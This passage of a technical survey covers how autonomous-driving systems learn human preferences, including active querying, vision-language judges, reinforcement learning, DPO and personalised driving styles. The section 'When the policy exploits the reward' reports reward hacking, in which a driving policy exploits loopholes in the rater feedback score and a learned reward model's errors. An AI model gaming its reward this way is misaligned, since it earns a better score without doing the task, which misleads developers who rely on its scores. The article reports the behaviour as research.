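The third step is the difficult one because there are several ways to measure how much a question narrows the distribution. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses the amount of probability that an answer removes, called volume. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes the rule as picking the question that removes the most volume even if the person gives the less helpful answer. Combined with the logistic formula, this rule favours questions whose two answers are as close as possible to equally likely. But an answer can be unpredictable simply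 because the person likes both options equally. Of the three questions in the table, the rule would pick the 12-second wait, which is the only useless one.

Information gain corrects for this. It takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each row's prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The gain is 0 bits for the 12-second wait, 0.05 for the 24-second wait and 0.08 for no wait. The subtraction penalises questions that people would struggle to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) argues for this kind of balance, because questions chosen only to reduce the software's uncertainty may be very difficult for a person.

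### What the driving experiments found

Sadigh and colleagues introduced active querying for driving preferences. For each question, their software computed a new pair of trajectories that a car could physically drive among other moving vehicles, rather than choosing a pair from a fixed list. In simulated driving, this method approached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not compute new ones.

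The computation is slow. In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving simulator, each new question took 79 seconds to generate, a long time to keep someone waiting. They cut this to about 5.5 seconds by preparing 500,000 pairs in advance and choosing ten questions at once. Their best method starts with the 200 most uncertain pairs, finds the two most similar, drops the less informative one and repeats until ten remain. The drawback is that the first nine answers can't be used to choose the tenth question.

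Ten people each answered 150 of these questions about driving. The reward function had four features, covering lane position, speed, heading and distance from other vehicles. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving in a test where the speed was fixed and the software only steered. The learned preferences were very similar across most participants, with two exceptions. One participant preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed.

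This shows that the method can learn basic driving from a manageable number of answers. It is weaker evidence of how much people's preferences differ, because four broad features can hardly capture how much room someone wants to leave a cyclist. Seventy is also a lot of questions to ask a car buyer.

One reason for the large number is that each comparison carries little information, as Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, therefore also asked people which feature was most responsible for their preference. The answer can be informative even when the preference is not. When people compare crossing with the 12-second wait, all three rows in the table predict the same vote, but a rater who cares more about the line is more likely to name it as the reason.

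Ten students each answered 20 questions that asked for a reason and 20 that did not. For each student, the team fitted one reward function to each set of answers and used both to generate driving in ten new scenes. The students chose the driving learned from the answers with reasons 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people's comparisons were also more consistent when they had to give a reason. The team suggests that this may be because the software then picked pairs that differed in only a few features, rather than because explaining helped.

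The study also let people skip the question about reasons. In simulations, skipping improved the learned weights. But learning got much worse when the software accounted for possible skips while choosing its questions. This surprised the team, and it shows that a more realistic model of the person doesn't guarantee better questions.

### Preferences that change with the traffic

All these methods assume that a person has one fixed set of weights. Someone who has spent 50 seconds behind a cyclist may weigh delay differently than when they first caught up, and a model with fixed weights would treat the change as noise.

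Basu, Bıyık and colleagues tried to learn such changes in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*. Their model gives each person two sets of weights, one for each mood, and a third set that determines how recent events affect the chance of being in each mood. Each question starts with a short scene, such as another car cutting in. The person then makes two comparisons, the second of which continues from the trajectory they chose in the first. The software can then check whether an experience in one step changes the person's preference in the next.

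The method worked on simulated people whose preferences switched, although the parameters for changing mood took longer to learn than the weights. In a study with ten real participants, however, the average rewards under each person's two sets of weights differed by only 6% to 12%, and the team found no significant dependence on mood. Participants did rate driving based on the learned weights above driving based on altered or random ones, so the model had learned something about their general preferences.

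The team offers two explanations. Only a small share of possible reward functions produce legal driving, so most of the questions went into finding those. The simulator may also have been too unrealistic to make anyone angry or impatient. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence that people want a car's trade-offs to change with the traffic is still weak.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes software that asks its questions during the drive. It estimates how much better its next action would be if it knew the answer to a question, and asks only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. In the cyclist example with a 12-second wait, crossing is the better option in all three rows of the table, so an answer would not change what the car does. With a 6-second wait, crossing is better in the first row and following is better in the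 other two, so asking might be worthwhile. In simulated motorway driving, the method scored higher than two alternatives while asking fewer questions. Myers and colleagues suggest that bothering a person is worth it to avoid an accident, but a passenger is unlikely to answer in time. Questions about lane choice or following distance seem more realistic.

### Training a model to judge

A planner may consider thousands of trajectories for every one a person could judge, so some researchers train a model to judge them instead. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images.

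A weakness in NAVSIM's rule-based score, EPDMS, motivated the work. The score gives zero for lane keeping if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, whatever the reason. A driver who moves over to pass a stopped vehicle may therefore score worse than a planner that stays in lane and makes little progress. Trained human drivers averaged only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1.

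Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories in which lane keeping conflicted with progress or the main difference was in progress. In each pair, one trajectory was recorded from a human driver and the other came from a fixed library. The model receives images from three front cameras, a map showing both trajectories, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for lane keeping and progress. It writes out its reasoning and picks a trajectory.

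The model first learned to imitate 1,100 explanations that GPT-5 wrote after being given the correct answers. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on the training pairs, with a reward for each correct choice. The first stage raised agreement with the test labels from 48.0% to 64.5%, and the second raised it to 76.0%. Without the first stage, the second made the model slightly worse.

| Judge | Agreement with the test labels |
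|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 without extra training | 55.2% |
| Trained classifier without a language model | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

EPDMS performs worse than chance here partly because the team selected scenes where it tends to be wrong. The trained classifier is a fairer baseline, and DriveCritic clearly outperforms it.

The 76% shows only how often DriveCritic agrees with one expert, because all 1,166 test labels come from the paper's main author. That expert chose the human trajectory in 912 of the pairs (78%), so a judge that always picked the human trajectory would have scored higher than DriveCritic, although it would be no use for comparing two new plans. DriveCritic also changed its choice in 18% of cases when the team swapped the order of the two trajectories.

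The training labels are even further from human judgment. No person labelled DriveCritic's individual training pairs, although Yang and colleagues describe it as trained on pairwise human preferences. For conflicts between lane keeping and progress, Song and colleagues assumed that the human trajectory was better, because their expert had chosen it in 92% of such test pairs. GPT-5 labelled the other pairs, following instructions that the team had condensed from the expert's guidelines. Its labels matched the expert's choices 82% of the time.

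### Letting the model choose the rules

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, made more use of human labels and gave the model a narrower task. Annotators watched 10,732 segments of human driving that had scored badly under the rules and decided whether each was reasonable. The model doesn't score a trajectory itself. It decides which of seven rules matter in the scene, and ordinary code then measures how well the trajectory follows them:

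score = Σ(g × w × s) / Σ(g × w)

Here s is the score for one rule, w is its fixed weight, and g is 1 if the model classifies the rule as relevant and 0 otherwise.

On 862 of the DriveCritic pairs, this approach agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 70.5% for picking the trajectory closer to the human one. The two papers give different accounts of where these labels came from, and *DriveJudge* attributes them to GPT-4 with human checking. The method also scored reasonable driving above unreasonable driving 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS. A smaller version of the model did so 78% of the time with the rules and 69% when it scored the driving directly. Language models seem to be better at recognising what matters in a scene than at measuring distances in it.

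The design makes the judge easier to inspect, because an engineer can see which rules it ignored. But ignoring a rule is a drastic way to make a trade-off. If the model treats lane keeping as irrelevant behind the cyclist, crossing the line carries no penalty, whereas the raters in the invented example might still want the car to wait a few seconds first. The training encourages this, because Sun and colleagues marked a rule as irrelevant when annotators accepted a drive that broke it. The annotators may have thought that the rule mattered, but less than something else.

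### The judge's own priorities

Tendencies that a language model acquired in earlier training can affect its judgments. In the pedestrian study by Yoldas and colleagues, Qwen-3's decision to stop depended heavily on how the text described the pedestrian, while GPT-4o's hardly did. A developer who used the two models as judges could get very different rankings of the same trajectories without asking for different values.

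This matters for the driving judges because both are built on Qwen models, DriveCritic on Qwen2.5-VL and DriveJudge on Qwen-3. Yoldas and colleagues gave models text descriptions and asked for a driving decision, so their results may not carry over to a model that compares trajectories on a map and has had further training. But that training mostly concerned lane keeping, progress and similar rules, so it probably did little to remove a bias about who is crossing the road. Neither team reports testing for such a bias.

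Measuring agreement with human labels is a poor way to detect such a bias. If one test pair in a hundred involved a pedestrian with a visible disability, a judge that got all of those pairs wrong would lose only one percentage point of agreement. The bias would have much more influence if a developer used the judge to produce training data. VL-DPO, for example, uses a vision-language model to generate comparisons, then trains the driving policy on them by direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward function. The policy would then learn the judge's priorities along with any that came from people, and developers would have no list of reward weights to check for them.

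## Using learned preferences to control the vehicle

A reward function or a set of votes affects driving only after a developer builds it into the vehicle's software. There are four main ways to do this, and the same votes about the cyclist can lead to different driving depending on the method.

| Method | What the developer needs | What the preferences act on |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cost in a planner | Features, fitted weights and a forecast of traffic | The choice of trajectory at every planning step |
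| Reinforcement learning | A trained policy and a reward that can score any trajectory | The policy's parameters, before the car drives |
| Direct preference optimisation | A trained policy and pairs of better and worse trajectories | The policy's parameters, before the car drives |
| Candidate selection | A trained policy and a scorer fast enough to run in the car | The final choice among the policy's proposals |

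All the methods except the planner start from a policy that already imitates human driving, and Yang and colleagues call these methods post-training. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language driving model, gives the usual reason for going beyond imitation. Imitation compares the policy with one recorded trajectory per scene, so it can penalise others that would have been just as safe.

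### A learned cost inside a planner

The simplest way to use learned preferences is to replace a planner's hand-set weights with learned ones, as Biswas and colleagues did in QuAD, and leave the rest of the planner unchanged. QuAD picks from a list of candidate trajectories, while some other planners start with one trajectory and keep adjusting it in whichever direction lowers the cost.

The weights fitted to the raters' votes were 3.75 for clearance, 0.8 for crossing the line and 1 for delay. With these weights, the penalty is 1.2 for following the cyclist, 0.8 for crossing the line and 3.0 for squeezing past. The planner always picks the option with the lowest penalty, so the car crosses the line every time, although 40 of the 100 raters would rather have followed.

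The main danger is that an optimiser checks far more trajectories than any rater has seen and tends to select those whose cost is wrongly low. For example, following the cyclist at 2 m instead of 12 m puts a car travelling at 5 m/s two seconds further ahead, which lowers the cost by 0.2. The gap is still above 1.5 m, so there is no clearance penalty, and the planner tailgates. The raters never saw a car tailgate, so they never approved of this.

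At least the cause is easy to find, because the costs are readable, and an engineer can add a feature for following distance.

### Reinforcement learning from ratings

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out trajectories, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A common version in driving research is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from work on language models. For each scene, it works like this:

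1. The policy samples several trajectories.
2. A reward function scores each of them.
3. The software calculates how each reward compares with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. An update raises the probability of trajectories with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, with a penalty for moving far from the original policy.

Under Waymo's rating scheme, following the cyclist could score 10, while crossing the solid line and squeezing past could each score 8. If the policy samples one trajectory that follows, one that crosses and two that squeeze past, the advantages are +1.73 for following and −0.58 for each of the others. The policy learns to follow, but not whether crossing the line to leave more room is better than squeezing past. If it never samples a trajectory that follows, all the rewards are 8 and all the advantages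 are zero, so it learns nothing from the scene.

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings as the reward in this way. Its policy, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, first learned to predict trajectories from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenarios. The team then trained it with GRPO on the 479 moments for which Waymo had published ratings. The reward was the rater feedback score, which measures how close a plan comes to a highly rated trajectory. This stage took 12 hours on four GPUs and raised the score on Waymo's hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99.

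That is a small gain on a scale from 4 to 10, but it required very little human judgment. Most of the policy's ability came from the earlier stage. On the validation scenes, the underlying model scored 5.59 without the driving data and 8.12 with it, while the drives recorded by Waymo's cars scored 8.13. Since those drives score well below 10, a policy should be able to learn something from ratings that it can't learn from imitation.

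In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a reason such gains tend to be small. A policy that has seen one recorded trajectory per scene mostly proposes slight variations on it, so there is little difference between them to rate. They trained a policy to produce a different trajectory for each of eight instructions, such as braking, turning left or changing lanes, and included all eight in every group. Reinforcement learning then raised the score on 100 held-out scenes from 7.70 to 8.21.

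With the same number of samples but only one instruction per scene, no version reached 8.00, and all eventually got worse. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the team used the same 100 scenes to choose when to stop training.

### When the policy exploits the reward

In one single-instruction version, the score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while the score on the held-out scenes fell. Lu and colleagues identify this as reward hacking, in which a policy earns more reward without getting better at the task.

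They point to two loopholes in the rater feedback score. It checks the plan's position only at three and five seconds, so it doesn't penalise deviations in between. It also uses the best match among the rated trajectories, so a policy can learn to aim for whichever one is easiest to match. For training, they therefore checked the position every second and replaced the best match with an average weighted towards the higher ratings. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the averaging. The best held-out score was 7.99 with the original reward, 8.15 with averaging alone and 7.97 with the extra checks alone.

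Neither change deals with the score's wide tolerances, so a policy still can't learn from this reward how much room to leave a cyclist.

Many teams use no human ratings at all. Yang and colleagues describe the common practice of taking the reward straight from a benchmark's rules, such as NAVSIM's original score, PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC and DAC check for at-fault collisions and for leaving the drivable area. EP is progress, TTC is time to collision and C is comfort, and every term runs from 0 to 1. If following the cyclist achieves 60% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect, it scores 0.83. Crossing the line and squeezing past both score 1, as long as the car is never on a collision course. A policy trained on this reward would learn to overtake, but the reward would not favour either way of doing it. The extended score, EPDMS, also penalises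 driving against traffic, so squeezing past could score highest of the three.

Yang and colleagues also warn that a composite reward may rise because one easy component improves. *HAD* (2026) compares training on the total reward with training on its components separately. Separate training raised the extended score from 87.8 to 88.6 and improved the collision and time-to-collision components, but progress fell from 88.1 to 87.4. The policy trained on the total reward may therefore have gained some of its score by making faster progress at the expense of safety.

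Results in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) need similarly careful interpretation. A policy trained only on the safety components of the reward scored 72.0. Adding progress to the reward raised the score to 82.4, and then adding comfort raised it to 85.3. These gains come partly from rewarding the policy for more of what the test measures.

A learned model can also supply the reward. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a policy using a vision-language model's predictions of PDMS. This raised the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator benchmark, from 40.2 to 51.4, but computing the reward from the rules still worked better. The policy can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

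### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward function. Its inputs are pairs of trajectories for the same scene, one preferred (w) and one rejected (l), and a frozen copy of the starting policy, called the reference. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))])

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to a trajectory, π_ref is the probability the reference assigns to it, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but the reward of a trajectory is now β times the logarithm of π / π_ref.

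Suppose the starting policy imitates the recorded drivers, so it follows the cyclist 20% of the time, crosses the line 50% and squeezes past 30%. A rater prefers crossing to squeezing. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 1, suppose an update moves crossing to 55% and squeezing to 20%:

log(55/50) − log(20/30) = 0.095 + 0.405 = 0.50

loss = −log σ(0.50) = 0.474

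The policy now squeezes past less often, as the rater wanted. The remaining five percentage points went to following, which this comparison didn't involve.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even while the preferred option becomes less likely. If crossing dropped to 45% and squeezing to 10%, the loss would be 0.315, lower than after the first update. The car would then follow as often as it crossed, although nobody had expressed a preference for following.

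β controls how far the votes can move the policy away from the recorded driving. The 100 raters voted 90 to 10 for crossing over squeezing and 60 to 40 for crossing over following. Training would settle at 75% crossing, 20% following and 5% squeezing with β = 1, but at over 99% crossing with β = 0.1, so a 60–40 vote would again become a near-certain decision. If the data records only the winner of each pair, the loss keeps falling as the policy becomes more extreme, and the developer has to stop the training or add something that counteracts this trend.

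### Pairs from rules, models and takeovers

People make few of the comparisons in the best-known driving systems that use DPO. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds its pairs from a mixture of human driving and NAVSIM's rules, because each has a weakness on its own. Imitation penalises a plan that stops two metres later than the human driver as much as one that stops two metres earlier, although only the later stop risks hitting the car in front. A policy trained only on the rules ignores how people drive and tends to become aggressive.

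The DriveDPO policy chooses among 8,192 typical human trajectories. In the first stage of training, it learned to favour trajectories that were close to the human driver's and had a high PDMS. In the second stage, the team sampled 1,024 trajectories per scene and used the one with the best combined score as the preferred option. The rejected option was the trajectory closest to the human's among those with a PDMS below 0.3, so the policy learned to avoid plans that look human but are dangerous.

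| Training | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying in the drivable area | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

Combining the two signals helped, and so did choosing the pairs carefully. When the team simply rejected the trajectory with the worst combined score, PDMS was 89.3 instead of 90.0.

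The table also shows how a composite score can hide a problem. Training on rules alone beat imitation by 4.7 points overall, although its shortfall from a perfect collision score was almost twice as large. Better progress and fewer departures from the drivable area outweighed the worse collision score.

DriveDPO's preference pairs reflect the priorities of NAVSIM's designers, combined with similarity to a single recorded drive, and no person judged them. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a predefined weighted score cannot capture every risk.

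*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) compares preference pairs from human raters with pairs made by a model. The driving policy proposes 12 trajectories per scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, receives camera images and a top-down view of each proposal, reasons step by step and picks one. Pairing its choice with each of the others gives 11 pairs. Waymo's raters scored three trajectories per scene, which gives three pairs.

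| Training | Rater feedback score | Average distance from the top-rated trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then model-made pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |
| Model-made pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |

Gemini's pairs led to the highest score, but this doesn't show that Gemini judges driving better than people do. There were almost four times as many Gemini pairs as human pairs, and they compared the policy's own proposals, while the human pairs compared trajectories that Waymo had prepared for its raters. The human pairs also brought the policy closer to the trajectory that raters liked best. A fairer test would have people and Gemini judge the same pairs.

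Without imitation, training on the model-generated pairs left the policy much further from the top-rated trajectories. This fits the weakness in the DPO loss, which does nothing to keep the preferred option likely. Shang and colleagues also kept their original training signal during DPO.

Takeovers seem like a natural source of human preference pairs, because a person who grabs the wheel rejects what the car was doing and demonstrates an alternative. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) developed a method for learning from such data, but they simulated the takeovers because public recordings were lacking. Their "expert" is PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the simulated world. It takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs strongly from that of the driving policy. The method treats the planner's actions as preferred and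 the policy's as rejected.

Each round of training first uses DAgger to teach the policy to copy the takeovers, then uses a variant of DPO that needs no reference model to make the rejected actions less likely. After several rounds, the driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 61.8 to 71.4, and the share of routes completed on time without violations rose from 25% to 41%. After a single round, the driving score was 63.6 with DAgger alone, 63.4 with preference training alone and 65.9 with both. The policy is still far behind its teacher, PDM-Lite, which scores 96.

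It is unclear whether the method would work as well with people, who take over for many reasons. If a driver tires of waiting behind the cyclist, takes the wheel and squeezes past, the method would record squeezing past as preferable to following the cyclist. A developer would need to ask drivers why they took over, or at least separate takeovers that prevented a collision from those that saved time.

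### Choosing among candidates while driving

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and select from its proposals. The policy samples a set of trajectories, a scorer rates them, and the car drives the highest-rated one. The scorer can be a fitted cost function, a reward model or a judge such as DriveCritic.

Selection can only find a good trajectory if the policy proposes one. Lu and colleagues tested four driving models by using human ratings to pick the best of 128 samples, which a car on the road couldn't do. All four still scored below the recorded drives, which scored 8.13. Sampling across eight instructions raised the best achievable score to 9.14.

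A realistic scorer gains much less than these ceilings would allow. In *VL-DPO*, using Gemini to choose among the 12 proposals gave a score of 7.30, compared with 7.23 for the policy's most probable trajectory.

More candidates also give the scorer more chances to make a serious mistake. If one candidate in a thousand is a dangerous trajectory that the scorer badly overrates, at least one will appear in 1% of scenes with 10 independent candidates and in 12% with 128. Sampling and scoring also delay the car's decisions. DPO avoids this delay because it uses the judge only to prepare the training data.

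In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) adjust a driving model while it is calculating a trajectory. The model, Alpamayo 1.5, first writes out its reasoning, which is sometimes wrong. A small controller sets how strongly that reasoning influences each step of the trajectory calculation. Seo and Joa trained the controller on 120 rated scenes without retraining the driving model. On 358 other scenes, the rater feedback score rose from 8.24 to 8.30.

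### Where the systems stand

Yang and colleagues collected results for NAVSIM and Bench2Drive in July 2026. Seo and Joa ranked published methods on Waymo's hidden test in October 2026. VL-DPO is not in the table because its policy used Waymo's internal data, so its scores aren't comparable with the others.

| System | Benchmark | Score | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO | NAVSIM (PDMS) | 90.0 | 94.9 (EvaDrive) |
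| DriveDPO | Bench2Drive (driving score) | 62.0 | 89.7 (TakeVLA) |
| TakeAD | Bench2Drive (driving score) | 71.4 | 89.7 (TakeVLA) |
| Poutine | Waymo hidden test (rater feedback score) | 7.99 | 8.14 (Seo and Joa) |

Poutine came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge and is now fifth among the published methods, but it is only 0.15 points from the top. Scores on NAVSIM are even closer together. Most of the systems in Yang and colleagues' survey that build on large pretrained models score between 89 and 92, and the human drivers score 94.8. Scores differ more on harder scenes. SpanVLA and EponaV2 score 90.3 and 90.4 on the standard test, but 40.1 and 52.0 on a harder set of scenes from the benchmark's second version.

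The average also changes little when priorities change, as Le Large and colleagues found when they varied their planner's weights. In *Coupled Alternating Refinement for Ego-trajectories* (2026), adding a progress bonus to the training reward raised PDMS from 88.74 to 88.84, and doubling the bonus lowered it to slightly below 88.74.

PDMS is also poorly suited to emergencies. Xu and colleagues, who built Waymo's dataset of rare scenes, point out that it heavily penalises driving partly off the road, even though a car may have good reason to do so to avoid a crash. They add that time to collision is hard to measure for something like a flock of birds.

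High scores on NAVSIM don't guarantee good closed-loop driving. EvaDrive's PDMS is slightly above the human drivers', yet it successfully completes only 40% of routes on Bench2Drive. Of the three systems in the survey with results on both benchmarks, AutoVLA has the lowest PDMS but by far the highest Bench2Drive driving score. Three systems are too few to establish a pattern, and the two benchmarks use different training data. In an earlier comparison of eight methods, the two kinds of score mostly agreed.

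Waymo's hidden test is open-loop as well, so it measures the quality of single plans. Seo and Joa also tested their controller in closed loop, in a simulator reconstructed from real drives. The simulated vehicle passed 262 of 300 scenes with the controller and 252 without it. This is encouraging, but each scene was run only once, so the difference could partly be luck.

Evidence from real roads is even scarcer. Road tests require a vehicle, a safety driver and permits, which most academic groups can't easily get. Yang and colleagues found a few systems with real-vehicle results, but the cars, sensors, routes and measures differ too much to compare them. DriveDPO, VL-DPO, Poutine and TakeAD report no road tests, and nobody asked passengers or cyclists whether the trained policies drove more like they wanted.

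### The simulated drivers a policy trains with

Closed-loop reinforcement learning needs a simulator in which other road users react to the car. *PerlAD* (2026) reports that its policy drove better as the share of training scenes with reactive traffic increased. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* that the most realistic simulated drivers are often not the best ones to train with.

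Researchers built eight models of motorway drivers. Three combine standard traffic formulas and three are neural networks. These six were fitted to the highD recordings, while the other two simulate drivers who move at random. For each model, the researchers trained a driving policy in traffic controlled by that model, with rewards for driving fast and safely. They then refitted the six non-random models to different recordings and tested every policy in traffic controlled by each of the eight models.

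The formulas looked most like real traffic and almost never caused crashes, whereas the neural networks had crash rates of 45% to 63%. But when one of the formulas, the Intelligent Driver Model, controlled the traffic, the policy trained with it did worse than five others, including all three trained with the neural networks.

Numerical measures of realism were not a reliable guide either. In the driving task, the network that ranked as most realistic on speeds, accelerations and gaps was one of the best training partners, but it had the highest crash rate. In a second task, in which a robot takes an object from a person, the partner that ranked highest on the same kind of comparison was the worst one to train with.

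Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult traffic may prepare a policy for surprises, as long as the traffic keeps some structure. Policies trained among randomly moving cars did poorly. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the test traffic also came from models rather than people, so the study doesn't show which training traffic best prepares a car for real roads.

The result also makes it harder to build preferences into a policy. A policy trained in a simulator where other cars crash half the time could learn to keep large gaps even if its reward heavily penalizes delay. If it then waits behind a cyclist, the cause may be the simulated traffic rather than what people said they wanted.

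## Whose preferences the car follows

Suppose a car is behind a cyclist, and its passenger is late and wants to squeeze past. Most people in a public survey might favour crossing the centre line, and the cyclist might want the car to wait until it can pass with plenty of room. A developer could train the car to do any of these, so someone has to decide whether it should follow the preferences of the passenger, the public or everyone the manoeuvre affects.

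### Placing a passenger among driving styles

Many people in Basu and colleagues' simulator study wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did, so copying a passenger's driving may not please them. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) therefore built *MAVERIC*, a system that copies a person's style and can then make it calmer or more aggressive.

MAVERIC describes each person's driving style with three numbers, coordinates in a space of styles. A neural network uses these numbers and the speeds and positions of nearby traffic to predict how fast the person would drive, how closely they would follow the car ahead and when they would change lanes. Conventional controllers then carry out these choices within safety limits.

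The network also learns to use the same coordinates to predict how aggressive people say they are on a questionnaire scored from 11 to 55. This gives the space a direction in which aggression rises. For a new driver, the software keeps the network fixed and fits only the three coordinates. It can then move them along that direction.

Thirty people supplied the training data by driving for ten minutes in a moving simulator, on a divided highway with light traffic and a 55 mph limit. Another 24 people drove the same road and then rode in four versions of the car. One version copied the rider's own driving, one was 15 questionnaire points more aggressive than the rider, one was 15 points less aggressive, and the last was as aggressive as the rider but differed in other ways.

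The copy of people's driving style matched their average speed with 93.6% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81%. Participants rated the aggressive version as more aggressive and the cautious version as less aggressive, as intended. More than 20% preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one.

Conscientious people tended to rate the cautious car as more competent than the car that copied their own driving. People who described themselves as fast drivers gave the aggressive car higher ratings, although some earlier studies had found that aggressive drivers want a calmer car. These results come from many correlations in a group of 24 people, and Schrum and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They have not yet worked out how far the car should depart from each person's own style. Asking passengers what they prefer might be more reliable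 than guessing from their personality. In a driving study by Myers and colleagues, people preferred software that chose questions by their expected value over simpler ways of asking.

### Habits and spoken instructions

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a vision-language driving model to both a person's habits and their instructions. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual trips, then drove the same 20 simulated scenarios, which included overtaking, merging and encounters with pedestrians.

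One network turns the written profile into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a stretch of driving. Training brings the two lists together when they belong to the same driver, by minimising

loss = −log [exp(sim(pₘ, bₘ) / t) / Σⱼ exp(sim(pⱼ, bₘ) / t)]

Here pₘ is the profile of driver m, bₘ is a piece of that driver's behaviour, sim measures similarity and t controls how sharply the formula separates drivers. The formula has the same form as the noisy-choice model. The fraction is the probability of picking the right profile for bₘ from all the profiles.

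The team then used GRPO to reward the driving model for matching the person's actions. After this training, the model could drive in a new person's style using only their questionnaire answers. A classifier assigned the model's driving to the right group of drivers on 11 of 12 routes for two drivers it had trained on, and on 10 of 12 for two new drivers. Ten evaluators rated the model's similarity to the four people's own driving between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10.

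A questionnaire reveals an impressive amount about a stranger's driving, but the profile includes demographic information, so the car might drive aggressively for a young man because other young men in the data did. Yang and colleagues class the method as preference-based, yet no driver compared two trajectories or said which style they wanted. The evaluation shows that the model can reproduce drivers' habits, which may differ from their preferences.

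Spoken instructions such as "I'm late for work" express a preference more directly. GPT-5 converts each instruction and scene into weights for this reward, and experts review the result:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

The safety reward is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. An instruction to hurry raises the weight on efficiency and lowers the threshold, so the car can accept tighter gaps without losing any safety reward.

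Wang and colleagues tested the model in closed loop on Bench2Drive, ending each route at the first collision. They also tested a version that kept the three weights the same and changed only the thresholds.

| Weights | Instruction | Average speed | Average travel time | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | Aggressive | 7.72 m/s | 26.9 s | 67.4% |
| Adjusted | Neutral | 6.34 m/s | 40.8 s | 71.0% |
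| Adjusted | Conservative | 6.18 m/s | 47.4 s | 71.6% |
| Fixed | Aggressive | 7.86 m/s | 19.7 s | 71.0% |
| Fixed | Conservative | 7.75 m/s | 22.5 s | 71.1% |

Adjusting the weights made the car respond much more to instructions, mostly by slowing down when the passenger asked for caution. When told to hurry, the car with adjusted weights drove slightly slower, took longer and completed fewer routes than the one with fixed weights. For the car with adjusted weights, an instruction to hurry cut average travel time by about a third compared with a neutral one, but lowered the share of successful routes from 71.0% to 67.4%.

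### Profiles in cars on sale

Drivers can already choose between driving styles. Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires constant supervision, has five speed profiles in the US, described in the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill uses slower lanes and rarely changes lanes, while Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry.

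Unlike MAVERIC, the profiles do not start from the driver's own style. They also combine speed with lane changes, so a driver who wants to overtake often but keep to the speed limit has no matching option. The definitions don't mention clearance to cyclists. The Standard profile depends on other drivers' habits, since matching the flow of traffic may mean speeding when most drivers speed.

Earlier versions of Tesla's FSD let drivers set a maximum speed. *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says Tesla's head of AI has no plans to restore this setting and calls it an "anti-pattern". Tesla wants to train the car to fit its occupants' preferences instead. Some owners complain that the Standard profile is too fast, and others that the Mad Max profile sometimes drives below the limit. The profiles change between software updates, but the driver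 remains liable for any speeding ticket.

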